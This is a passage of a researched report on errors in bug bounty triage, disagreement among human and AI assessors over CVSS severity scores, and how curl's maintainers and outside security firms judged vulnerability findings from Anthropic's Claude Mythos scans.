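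GitGuardian could harmlessly prove that it had a leaked key by signing something with it. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue and revoke website certificates, asked for this proof. GitGuardian submitted 2,200 certificates this way, and the authorities revoked most of them within 48 hours.

This is close to an independent second verdict on the rejected reports, but an authority has to decide only whether a key has leaked, while a bounty triager also has to decide how much the leak matters. Still, a report of a leaked key that still protects a website is surely worth passing on to the website's owner.

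Asking for a proof of concept is usually sensible, especially now that AI has made plausible reports easy to produce. But the triagers were wrong to ask for proof of the harm when proof of possession would have been enough. Oyama and colleagues cite the case as direct evidence that rules against spam also burden capable researchers.

Some programmes exclude all reports of leaked credentials. A platform representative told GitGuardian that stolen credentials often come from criminal markets, and that paying for them could encourage the trade. This is a good reason not to pay for such reports, but it doesn't justify leaving the credentials active. GitGuardian suggests that programmes accept these reports and require reporters to disclose where they found the credentials.

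### Google: when intended behaviour changes

For years Google told developers that they could put certain keys on public web pages, because the keys did little more than identify whom to bill for services such as Maps. In November 2025 Truffle Security, a firm that looks for leaked credentials, reported that some of these keys now also gave access to Gemini, Google's AI model. The keys' owners had done nothing to permit this and might not know about it.

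On 25 November, four days after the report, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Truffle Security objected and sent examples of exposed keys from Google's own websites. On 2 December Google reclassified the report as a bug and raised its severity, according to Truffle Security's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. A Google spokesperson told The Hacker News (2026) that the company had worked with the researchers and was blocking attempts to reach Gemini with leaked keys. Google later decided to replace the old keys. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* gives September 2026 as the deadline after which Gemini would reject them entirely.

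The first verdict would have been right a few years earlier, because the keys were public by design and were harmless until Google connected them to something valuable. As with Elastic's Watcher, a triager had to know what the product was supposed to do, but here the accepted answer was out of date. A written list of things that are not security issues, like curl's, could go out of date in the same way.

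### What the rejections have in common

The Facebook case was the only one in which the triager failed to see that the behaviour occurred, partly because the report lacked detail. In the other cases, the behaviour was easy to confirm, but the triagers misjudged whether it mattered. They misread a scope rule at Valve and applied one too literally at Zendesk. They demanded unsuitable proof for the leaked keys and relied on an old idea of what was safe at Google.

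Better reproduction would therefore have prevented few of these errors. HackerOne reproduced the Steam attack, but the report was still rejected. Reporters generally got vendors to act by showing the consequences to people the vendors couldn't ignore, such as Zuckerberg, Zendesk's customers or the press.

Apple may have made similar mistakes. Tsai (2026), in *No Bounty for Mysk*, collects complaints from Mysk, a security research team. Mysk reported that Apple's Passwords app fetched website icons over an unencrypted connection. Mysk says Apple told it this wasn't an issue, then fixed it after a long discussion and paid nothing. Apple's side of the exchange is missing, so it's uncertain why Apple first dismissed the report.

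The pattern may partly reflect which mistakes are easier to expose. When a triager cites a written rule, the reporter can publish the rule next to the flaw to show that it doesn't fit. A reporter whose flaw the triager couldn't reproduce has much less to show, and may conclude that there was no flaw. Triagers could fail to reproduce real flaws far more often than the famous cases suggest.

### Queues built never to miss

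These errors occur even though the people who designed triage tried hard to avoid them. Ellis says that Bugcrowd and many others built their queues to avoid dismissing a real vulnerability "at almost any cost". One reason he gives is that the next person to find the flaw might not report it. A vendor that wrongly rejects a report can also lose the reporter. Mysk, for example, says it will no longer submit bugs through Apple's programme.

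But giving a report the benefit of the doubt helps only if somebody investigates it. A scope rule lets a triager close a report without deciding whether the flaw is real, and HackerOne's mediator gave workload as a reason for having such rules. Shortcuts like this make it practical to give other reports the benefit of the doubt, but triagers also used them to reject Kravets's and Daniel's reports.

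Triagers have more reason to take shortcuts when a smaller share of reports describe real flaws. Suppose missing a flaw harms a vendor as much as losing 100 hours of an engineer's time. If one plausible report in 20 is real, spending an hour checking each one saves five hours per report on average. If one in 200 is real, that hour saves only half an hour, so the vendor would do better to close some plausible reports without checking them. For vendors with more to lose from a missed flaw, checking remains worthwhile even when a smaller share of reports are real.

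### How many rejected reports were real?

Known errors are a poor guide to the total because they depend on reporters who persisted. Facebook dismissed another valid report in January 2013, months before Shreateh's. In *A bug worth 4200$*, the reporter says he probably hadn't explained the flaw well. He tried again with a real example, and Facebook confirmed the flaw, fixed it and paid him $4,200. The case caused no scandal, and the error is public only because he blogged about it. If a reporter gave up after the first reply, only Facebook would have a record of the error.

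Reporters can often ask a platform to reopen or mediate a report. The success rate of these requests would be useful to know, but it wouldn't give the error rate for all rejections. Suppose triagers reject 1,000 reports, 20 reporters object and five of them win. A quarter of the contested rejections were wrong, but the proven errors are only 0.5% of all rejections, and nobody has rechecked the other 980. The formal appeals in blockchain audit contests have the same limit, since they test only the verdicts that somebody contests. Mediators can also repeat the original mistake, as they did in the Zendesk case.

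A vendor could get an unbiased estimate of how many valid reports its triagers rejected by rechecking a random sample of rejections, but this takes a lot of work. In the earlier invented example, the triager dismisses one real flaw in ten, and 50 of the year's 1,000 reports are real. The five dismissed flaws are therefore mixed in with roughly 900 correctly rejected reports. A random sample of 100 rejections would miss all five more than half the time. For a 95% chance of finding even one, the vendor would have to recheck about 400 rejections, which at an hour each is ten weeks of full-time work.

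Jesse Li-Yates sent 95 reports to Google's programme for Android and its own devices, nearly all with a working proof of concept, and earned $250 in total. *justafewbugs* (Li-Yates, 2026) describes how he compared the function he had complained about in each closed report with the code in Google's current software. Google had fixed eight of the faults, in each case by adding a check or permission where he had said one was missing. It had closed all eight reports as duplicates or as "not a vulnerability".

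Some of the eight rejections may have been correct, because Google may already have known about the duplicates, and vendors fix many bugs that aren't vulnerabilities, as curl does. Li-Yates also has an obvious interest in the result. But he found more than a dozen other faults still in the code after Google had closed his reports as duplicates, infeasible or impossible to reproduce, and some of those may be real vulnerabilities too. His method is the most useful part, because a vendor could compare all its rejected reports with later fixes and reread any that pointed to the exact place it fixed.

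### Planting flaws on purpose

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes that organisations insert flaws into their own software and pay people to find them. The main aim is to attract more researchers by ensuring that there is something to find, since a prize for finding a real flaw is worth little if there may not be one.

In their model a researcher searches when

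v × μ × Φ(q) + vₐ × Φ(qₐ) > cost of searching,

where v is the prize for a real flaw, μ is the chance that it exists, and Φ(q) is the chance of winning the prize if it does. That chance rises with q, the probability that someone who searches will find the flaw. The second term is the same calculation for the planted flaw, with μ equal to one.

Their small example has two researchers and a real flaw that exists half the time. With a budget of 0.5, a quarter of the flaw's value to the organisation, the researchers have a 12% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Moving part of the budget to a planted flaw attracts more searching and raises that chance to 21%. The organisation's expected gain after paying prizes rises by about 26%. With a budget above about 0.94, the planted flaw no longer helps because the organisation can already attract as much searching as it wants.

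Gersbach and colleagues also suggest that planted flaws could reduce invalid reports. An organisation could start by reading reports from people who have found a planted flaw, treating that as a sign of quality. They argue for this in a paragraph and don't model or test it. Their main result also makes it less promising, because the best planted flaw for attracting researchers is one that everybody who searches will find. Finding it would still separate people who looked at the software from people who invented a report, but it wouldn't show who can tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Many of curl's reporters got that distinction wrong in 2026.

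Planted flaws could test triagers as well, although Gersbach and colleagues don't propose this. The organisation would keep the flaw's location secret from its triagers and wait for outsiders to report it. If a triager dismissed such a report, the organisation would know the rejection was wrong without needing a second opinion. It could also test triagers by slipping prepared reports into the queue, but someone on its side would have to write them, whereas reports of a planted flaw come from real reporters, some as terse as Shreateh. If several people report the same planted flaw, the organisation can see how much the verdict depends on the wording.

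The organisation would have to choose flaws that test for the errors triagers are known to make. A flaw that exposes private data by a method the scope rules seem to exclude, as Daniel's did, would be a better test than an obvious buffer overflow, which would show only that triagers can recognise easy cases. The flaw should be in a separate test copy of the software, since attackers could exploit it in the real one.

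A small test would give only a rough estimate. If triagers rejected two of 20 reports of planted flaws, the true rate of false rejection could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. Planted flaws also can't be used to measure false acceptances. For that, the organisation would need reports that it knows to be wrong.

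## Severity ratings: an experiment on whether assessors agree

A triager who accepts a report still has to rate how serious the flaw is. By then everyone involved agrees that the flaw exists, but they often disagree about its severity, and sometimes the same person rates the same flaw differently on a second assessment.

### From eight entries to a score

FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, an assessor rates a flaw on eight base metrics, seven of which have numerical weights.

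| Entry | What the assessor decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker can attack from | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
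| User interaction | Whether somebody else must take part, for instance by opening a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm reaches beyond the vulnerable component | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three entries) | How much the attacker can read, alter or disrupt | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If the scope is unchanged, the formula in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* is

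impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))
exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction.

The score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A changed scope usually raises the score. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

A flaw in Veeam's backup software shows how much a severity rating depends on its entries. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-24286*, someone with the backup operator role could modify backup jobs, which might let them run their own code. HackerOne, which issued the CVE, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) agreed on the first five entries: the attack works over a network, is simple, needs high privileges, needs no help from a user, and leaves the scope unchanged. These entries give an exploitability of 1.23.

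HackerOne entered "high" for all three kinds of harm, which makes sense if the attacker can run code on the server. This gives an impact of 5.87 and a score of 7.2, or high. NVD's analysts found evidence only of harm to integrity, since the attacker alters backup jobs. Their rating gives an impact of 3.60 and a score of 4.9, or medium. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-24286 (GCVE-0-2025-24286)* also lists the 4.9 score. Both ratings are defensible, depending on whether assessors count what the attacker might do next.

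The difference can affect payment and repair. HackerOne's *Severity* says programmes use the rating to set bounty ranges. Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* says FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires providers to use NVD's score as a flaw's original risk rating.

NVD's *CVE FAQs* says that CVSS is not a measure of risk. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with other scoring systems, including one that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. The study sorted the scores into levels and found that CVSS agreed with the other systems about as often as chance would predict.

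### What 196 assessors entered

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to rate flaws from short written descriptions. The participants had used the system for 6.5 years on average. Each rated four of the eight flaws in the study.

The study focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope because experienced assessors had said these entries caused arguments over common types of flaw. Its results therefore probably overstate disagreement on an ordinary flaw. The last column below gives the chance that two participants picked at random would agree, calculated from the shares.

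| Flaw | Entry | Answers | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF opened in Chrome | Attack vector | Network 70%, local 30% | 58% |
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | Local 60%, network 40% | 52% |
| Banking app that accepts fake servers | Attack vector | Network 60%, adjacent network nearly 30% | about 45% |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User interaction | Required 76% | 64% |
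| Stored cross-site scripting | User interaction | Required 58% | 51% |
| Five of the flaws | Scope | Unchanged 60%, changed 40% | 52% |

Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click a prepared link, which clearly counts as user interaction. In the stored kind, the code sits on a web page and runs for anyone who visits. FIRST's published examples count the visit as interaction, but many participants didn't.

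Participants' answers on scope hardly depended on which flaw they were rating. One participant wrote that "if you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". By FIRST's examples, the scope changes for both cross-site scripting flaws and stays the same for the other three, but participants split about 60 to 40 on all five.

The Acrobat flaw scores 7.8 with FIRST's entries. Changing the attack vector to "network" raises the score to 8.8, and changing the scope as well raises it to 9.6, which is critical.

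Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how often participants gave FIRST's answer. Those who consulted the documentation during assessments did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. Some of the disagreement is therefore error that better guidance could reduce. But the documentation doesn't settle every rating. Wunder and colleagues point out that one passage supports "local" for the Acrobat flaw, while another supports "network" if the victim could load the file either locally or over a network.

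The survey also tested people working alone, but at work 55% of them always or often had colleagues review their scores. These reviews may catch some mistakes before anyone acts on the scores.

### The same people nine months later

Nine months later, 59 of the participants re-rated two of the flaws they had rated before, mixed with two they had not seen. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of these participants gave a different severity level the second time.

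That figure appears to count everyone who changed at least one of two ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. If each rating had a 43% chance of changing, independently of the other, about 68% of people would change at least one.

| Flaw | Ratings | Same level | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server that reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
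| Acrobat PDF | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Cookie without a protective setting | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Participants lowered nearly as many ratings as they raised, so they had not simply become stricter. The descriptions were the same and nobody had a bounty at stake, so the most likely explanation is inconsistency. Ratings of typical flaws may change less often, because the researchers chose the stored cross-site scripting and Acrobat flaws for the follow-up after participants had disagreed about them more than about similar flaws.

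Two assessors are unlikely to agree reliably on flaws that each rates differently the second time. This inconsistency also means that a reporter who asks the same triager to reconsider a severity rating might get a different answer without offering new evidence.

### How often NVD matches HackerOne

HackerOne publishes CVSS entries for the CVEs it issues. An NVD analyst then makes a separate set of entries from each CVE's public description and its links, and a second analyst checks them. Software compares NVD's entries with HackerOne's (NVD). The agreement figure is the share of individual entries that match.

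NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) shows that 140 of 176 entries match (79.5%), but the entries come from only 22 CVEs. Two days earlier, 82.4% matched, based on 17 CVEs (NVD, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/08/2026*, 2026).

The two sets match on four entries in five, but all eight entries match for only one of the 22 flaws. The formula gives the two sets different severity levels for 14 flaws. NVD's level is higher for seven of these and lower for the other seven, and the two scores are 1.3 points apart on average.

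The 79.5% is also less impressive because the same few values recur in most entries. Someone who never read a description could have matched NVD on 134 of the 176 entries, or 76%, by always entering a simple network attack that needs no privileges or user interaction, leaves the scope unchanged and does high harm of all three kinds. Those values were picked with hindsight, but HackerOne matched only six more entries.

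HackerOne may have been right in many of the mismatches. It rated ten of the flaws as complex to attack, and NVD's analysts accepted only one of those ratings. For the other nine, they wrote that they had found none of the conditions that make an attack complex, such as having to intercept a connection. HackerOne or the vendor may have known of such a condition that the public description left out. Where a description didn't say the harm was limited, the analysts often rated it "high".

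This record can't be compared directly with the experiment. NVD's figure covers all eight entries and whatever flaws HackerOne published, while the experiment concentrated on three difficult entries. The participants all read the same text, but HackerOne and NVD may have had different information. NVD also counts entries, while the 68% in the follow-up is a share of people. Counting severity levels in both makes the figures more comparable, though the flaws still differ.

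| Who is compared | What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne and NVD | A single entry | 140 of 176 (80%) |
| HackerOne and NVD | All eight entries | 1 of 22 (5%) |
| HackerOne and NVD | The severity level | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| One person, nine months apart | The severity level | 67 of 118 (57%) |

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) also found frequent disagreement, in a much larger comparison. It examined about 44,000 CVEs that both NVD and the issuing organisation had scored, and the two scores differed for 26,931 (61%).

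Bounty platforms were especially likely to differ from NVD on the harm entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reporters may stress certain harms to earn more, but they found no significant tendency for the platforms' overall scores to be higher than NVD's. There is no such tendency in HackerOne's 22 CVEs either. Sixteen of the mismatches there concern harm, and HackerOne's entry is lower in eight of those.

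The study reports that agreement has improved since 2025. Before then, 48% of issuers rated their typical CVE differently from NVD on at least one entry, compared with 16% afterwards. But the study counts a CVE as agreed when NVD gave no rating of its own. NVD has had a large backlog since early 2024, so missing ratings could account for some of the improvement.

Such ratings will become more common. NIST (2026), the standards institute that runs NVD, announced in April that it would no longer routinely score a CVE that already has a score from its issuer. The change saves work but removes most of the second scores that made these comparisons possible.

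### Mistakes and differences in use

Carrying out an attack can expose an error in a flaw's severity rating. Two analysts exploited a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers, and Zhang and colleagues then asked them to rate it. NVD, Red Hat and Canonical had all entered that the attacker needs no privileges. They were apparently wrong, because the analysts had needed full administrator rights inside the container and rated the privileges required as "high".

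Assessors also disagree in ways that no experiment can settle. A flaw may be harder to exploit on a version of Linux that comes with extra protections switched on. That version's distributor is right to score the flaw lower than NVD does, though anyone running Linux without those protections can rightly ignore the lower score. Zhang and colleagues list this as a cause of disagreement, under the heading "Divergence is not an error".

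Stenberg refuses to publish CVSS scores for curl. His main reason, he argues in *CVSS is dead to us*, is that the system works only if the assessor knows how people use the product, and curl runs in too many ways for that. The curl team instead rates each flaw at one of four levels, from low to critical, based on its knowledge of the code.

Others then fill in the missing score. In December 2024 CISA rated a curl flaw 9.1, or critical, although the curl team had rated it low because it needed an unusual combination of circumstances. Stenberg got 5.3 when he used the calculator himself, and he asked CISA to lower its score to 5.3 or lower. CISA changed it to 3.4 within 90 minutes without explaining why.

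The episode is good evidence that CISA's first score was careless, but weaker evidence against CVSS. CVSS has optional entries that let organisations adjust a score to their own circumstances, although only 55% of Wunder's participants used any of the optional scores at work. Stenberg replies that a single score can't suit every user. That is true, but it also applies to curl's four levels. They imply less precision than a score out of ten, and people who know the code choose them, but each flaw still gets one level for everybody.

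### Judging existence and judging severity

Whether a flaw exists depends on the software, and assessors can often check by running a reproducer. Severity also depends on who uses the software, what they keep on it, and how far the assessor imagines an attack going. HackerOne and NVD both treated all 22 flaws as real but rated 14 of them at different severity levels. That record can't include disputes about whether a flaw exists, because a rejected report gets no CVE.

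Assessors sometimes use a severity rating to express doubt about whether something is a vulnerability. The web server that reveals its software version and the cookie without a protective setting make other attacks easier but do no damage themselves. Under CVSS's rules, their severity should be "none", but only 9.2% of participants chose that for the server and 7.1% for the cookie. One participant deliberately entered a physical attack vector to force a low score. The curl project likewise treats a flaw as an ordinary bug instead of a vulnerability if it judges the flaw too minor to count as low severity.

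An AI critic could likewise be right that a piece of work contains a mistake but wrong about how much it matters. A test that reproduces the mistake would help the judge decide whether it exists, but not how serious it is.

### Version 4.0 and AI raters

CVSS 4.0 has eleven entries. It replaces scope with separate entries for harm to other systems and splits attack complexity in two. Scope and attack complexity account for 17 of the 36 mismatches between HackerOne and NVD, so the revision at least addresses entries on which assessors disagreed.

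In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, using version 4.0's entries and ten factors specific to AI. Pairs of raters reached the same severity level 92% of the time. But the raters had first practised on two examples, and nobody rated the threats with version 3.1 for comparison. The 92% is also not corrected for chance agreement, which would be more likely if most of the threats belonged at the same level.

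AI raters do poorly on some of the same entries as people. In *From Description to Score* (2025), GPT-5 gave the published answer 89% of the time for user interaction, 77% for scope and 68% for availability. For attack vector, its rate was 84.7%, barely above the study's baseline of 83.9%. In *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, was also weakest on the three harm entries, at 64–68%.

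Small language models also often get the arithmetic wrong. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) found that, without special training, the score a model gave matched its own entries in only 3.4% of cases. Using a calculator to compute the score from the entries fixes this. After training, the severity level was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a much simpler method based on word frequencies.

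In these studies, a rating is right if it matches a published one, but published ratings conflict with one another. Zhang and colleagues took an earlier model that predicts CVSS entries and tested it on ratings from different organisations. On ratings from Wordfence, a WordPress security company, the model's accuracy for user interaction was about 40% below the figure its developers had reported. An AI rater that matched one organisation's ratings perfectly would also reproduce that organisation's mistakes.

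## Anthropic's open-source scans: the same findings judged twice

Assessors in the CVSS studies disagreed about flaws that everyone had already accepted as real. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has published figures from the earlier stage of deciding whether a finding is real. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

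Outside security firms reviewed some of the findings and judged about nine in ten to be real. curl's maintainers reviewed 45 findings from a later scan and confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities. Both figures are probably accurate, because the firms and the maintainers answered different questions about different findings.

### From candidate to patch

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scan works. Researchers give the model a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, and ask it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, runs the program to check suspected vulnerabilities, and either gives up or writes a report with a proof of concept. Another copy of the model then judges whether the report is "real and interesting". This step is meant to remove bugs that are technically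 valid but would affect almost nobody.

Anthropic then passes findings to one of six security firms it has hired. The firm tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real and how severe, and writes a report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers decide whether to fix it and whether to publish an advisory.

One finding was a flaw in MinIO, a program for storing large amounts of data. Claude rated it critical, and the outside firm lowered that to high. MinIO's maintainers also accepted that the flaw existed, but they settled on medium because an attacker would already need a top-level credential for the system and could then only read data, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

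Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard. The May figures below come from Help Net Security and the November ones from Anthropic (2026).

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates proposed by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by the firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
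| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The most widely quoted figures cover only the findings that Claude itself rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports 6,202 of these among the May candidates. Reviewers, nearly all of them from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and rated 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical. They rated the other 493 real findings less serious than Claude had, and judged 165 not to be real.

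Anthropic sends many findings directly to maintainers without having the firms check them, often at the maintainers' request. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports maintainers had received (63%) had not gone through the firms' check, whose success rate Anthropic publishes.

### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic's "true positive rate" is the share of reviewed findings that the firms judge real. It measures Claude's precision as judged by the firms, and only on the findings they reviewed. In November, 83% of the candidates had not been reviewed by anyone outside Anthropic, except any maintainers who had received them directly.

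The rate is generous because it includes "won't fix" findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). These are real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to address, for example because the project doesn't try to defend against that kind of attack or because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic includes them because it learns the maintainers' opinion only after the firm has finished. That is fair, but it means a true positive can be a bug that the maintainers don't consider a vulnerability. Anthropic also concedes that the firms sometimes get a verdict wrong.

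Duplicates count as true positives because a second report of a real bug is still correct, but they can inflate precision. Suppose Claude makes ten distinct claims, eight of them true. If it reports each true claim three times and each false one once, 24 of its 26 findings are correct. Its precision is 92%, although only 80% of its distinct claims are true.

How Anthropic chose findings for review matters more. Carlini and colleagues explain that they sent the most severe ones to human reviewers first. The May figures are consistent with this, since reviewers had looked at 28% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical but under 1% of those it rated lower (about 150 of 16,817). Echo, a security company that Help Net Security cites, warns that the 90.8% may describe only the best candidates.

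The warning is reasonable, but two signs suggest that the bias is modest. About 94% of the roughly 150 lower-rated findings were also real. And if Anthropic had sent out its most convincing candidates first, the share judged real should have fallen as the firms reviewed more of them, but it rose to about 96% of the 4,476 findings they reviewed between May and November. Newer models may have supplied better candidates in the meantime, and duplicates may account for some of the rise, so this does not prove that the unreviewed findings are as good.

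The type of flaw also helps explain such high rates. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects these errors when the program runs, so a false report is easy to catch before anyone sends it. An earlier Claude model produced 112 such reports about Firefox, and all of them were real.

### curl's verdicts on Claude

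curl's maintainers received Claude's findings without a firm's review. In May 2026 somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code, about 178,000 lines, and sent the team a report. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, recounts that it listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work the team accepted one, at low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes.

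"Confirmed" meant that the model had checked each finding against the source code. That check can show what the code does, but not whether curl's developers had ever promised different behavior. The same report listed about twenty bugs that Claude did not consider vulnerabilities, and almost all of them were real. Claude was good at finding bugs in curl but much worse at judging which ones were security threats.

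The November findings showed the same weakness on a larger scale. They came from a free service for open-source projects, which Anthropic announced in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic created the service because the firms could not keep up. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, projects that sign up get the models' reports before any human has reviewed them.

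curl joined at the end of October. On 5 November it received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity by Anthropic's own analysis. Stenberg filed each as a public issue, spreading them over several days to spare his colleagues.

| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
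| Backwards | 1 |

The backwards finding reported curl's correct behaviour as a flaw. Its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Most described problems that no user had ever run into. They were also too long, and although many included patches, the team usually had to work out the fix itself. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

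Stenberg would have judged Anthropic's scanner quite differently if he had considered only what it found in September. On September 15, before curl signed up, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to find the high-severity flaw that curl fixed in its October release. The flaw was in curl's code for HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers over one connection. If someone uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could pause the upload and then cancel it. curl would free the memory it had used for that transfer but keep a pointer to it. Data from the server could later occupy the same memory, and curl could then run instructions that the attacker had chosen.

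An attack would need an upload of about the right size and a particular pattern of memory use, which differs between systems. A crash was therefore far more likely than a takeover, so the team rated the flaw high rather than critical. It still confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called the report and its reproducer awesome.

Neither the praise nor the 11% shows how many flaws the scans miss. On 24 August Stenberg had written that Mythos couldn't find any more problems in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security was showing an empty list. An empty list contains no false reports, but the tool may still have missed real flaws. AISLE, which sells a competing tool, then ran its own system on curl, and *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that it found six vulnerabilities. Three weeks later,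 Anthropic's own scanner found a more serious one.

### How 90% and 11% fit together

For a finding to count as a vulnerability at curl, it has to describe a real problem, and the problem has to affect security. The confirmed rate is therefore

share describing a real problem × share of those problems that are vulnerabilities.

For the 45 November findings this is 41/45 × 5/41, or 91% × 12%, which gives 11%. The 91% is almost the same as the firms' 90.6%, but this is partly luck, since with only 45 findings the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 98%. Still, curl's record gives no reason to think the firms exaggerated how often Claude finds something real.

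| Standard | curl: 45 findings that Claude rated medium or low | Reviewers: 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a real problem | 91% | 90.6% |
| Maintainers accept it as a vulnerability | 11% | No figure |
| Judged high or critical | 0% | 62.4% |

The firms' standard for "real" differs from curl's standard for "something is wrong". Some of curl's 36 ordinary bugs were probably too far-fetched to matter in practice. Under Anthropic's definition, one firm could count these as true positives that the maintainers won't treat as vulnerabilities, while another might reject some of them. A firm's verdicts on the same 45 findings would show how much of the gap comes from the definition, but nobody has published any.

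Severity explains much of the rest. A finding that Claude rates low is close to the border between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug. If maintainers apply a slightly stricter standard than Claude does, they will class most low-rated findings as ordinary bugs, but hardly ever a flaw that lets a server run code on someone's computer. The 11% is also below the 15–16% that curl had confirmed in the spring, partly because the team had since adopted a stricter standard. The 11% is therefore a poor guide to how maintainers would receive Claude's more serious findings.

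curl was also an unusually hard place to find flaws. By May, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes there. With fewer flaws left to find, a larger share of any scanner's findings will be wrong. At Mozilla, by contrast, developers found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't give the number of findings that Mozilla rejected, so this shows that curl was not typical but provides no rate to compare with the 11%.

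The May scan is harder to reconcile with the firms' figure. The team thought only two of its five findings described something that needed attention. If Claude's findings were right 90.6% of the time, a result that bad would occur in fewer than one in a hundred five-finding scans. A firm might have counted the three documented shortcomings as real but outside the project's responsibilities, making all five findings true positives. Otherwise, Claude did much worse on curl than the firms' reviews suggest.

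Maintainers with limited time need the information in the middle row of the table, but that row is empty for the serious findings. The dashboard gives the number of reports that maintainers have "acknowledged" (3,635 in November), but "acknowledged" means only that they replied.

### Severity along the chain

Carlini and colleagues reported the earliest figures on severity in April. Contractors reviewed 198 of Claude's reports, and their severity rating matched Claude's exactly in 89% of them and was within one level in 98%.

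By May the agreement had clearly dropped. Reviewers lowered the rating to below high for 31% of the 1,587 serious findings that proved real, so exact agreement was at most 69%. The contractors in April may have had more clear-cut flaws to rate. Claude's rating may also have influenced them if they could see it before they gave their own, as Elastic found with reporters' wording.

Maintainers rate severity lower still. Help Net Security describes 27 findings that had received CVEs by May. Claude had rated eight of them critical, but the maintainers and independent scorers agreed with that rating for only one. They changed the severity of 14 of the 27 findings, lowering 13 and raising one.

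One of the downgraded findings concerned Temporal, software that runs long sequences of tasks across many machines. After reading the code, Claude described an attacker taking control of other customers' tasks and rated the flaw critical. Temporal's maintainers, who knew how people deployed the software, scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks they knew about.

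The largest comparison of Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' comes from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at published findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity suspects that a prompt written by a severity expert would produce better ratings. He also complains that Anthropic doesn't publish the CVSS entries behind Claude's ratings, so outsiders can't tell which judgements were wrong.

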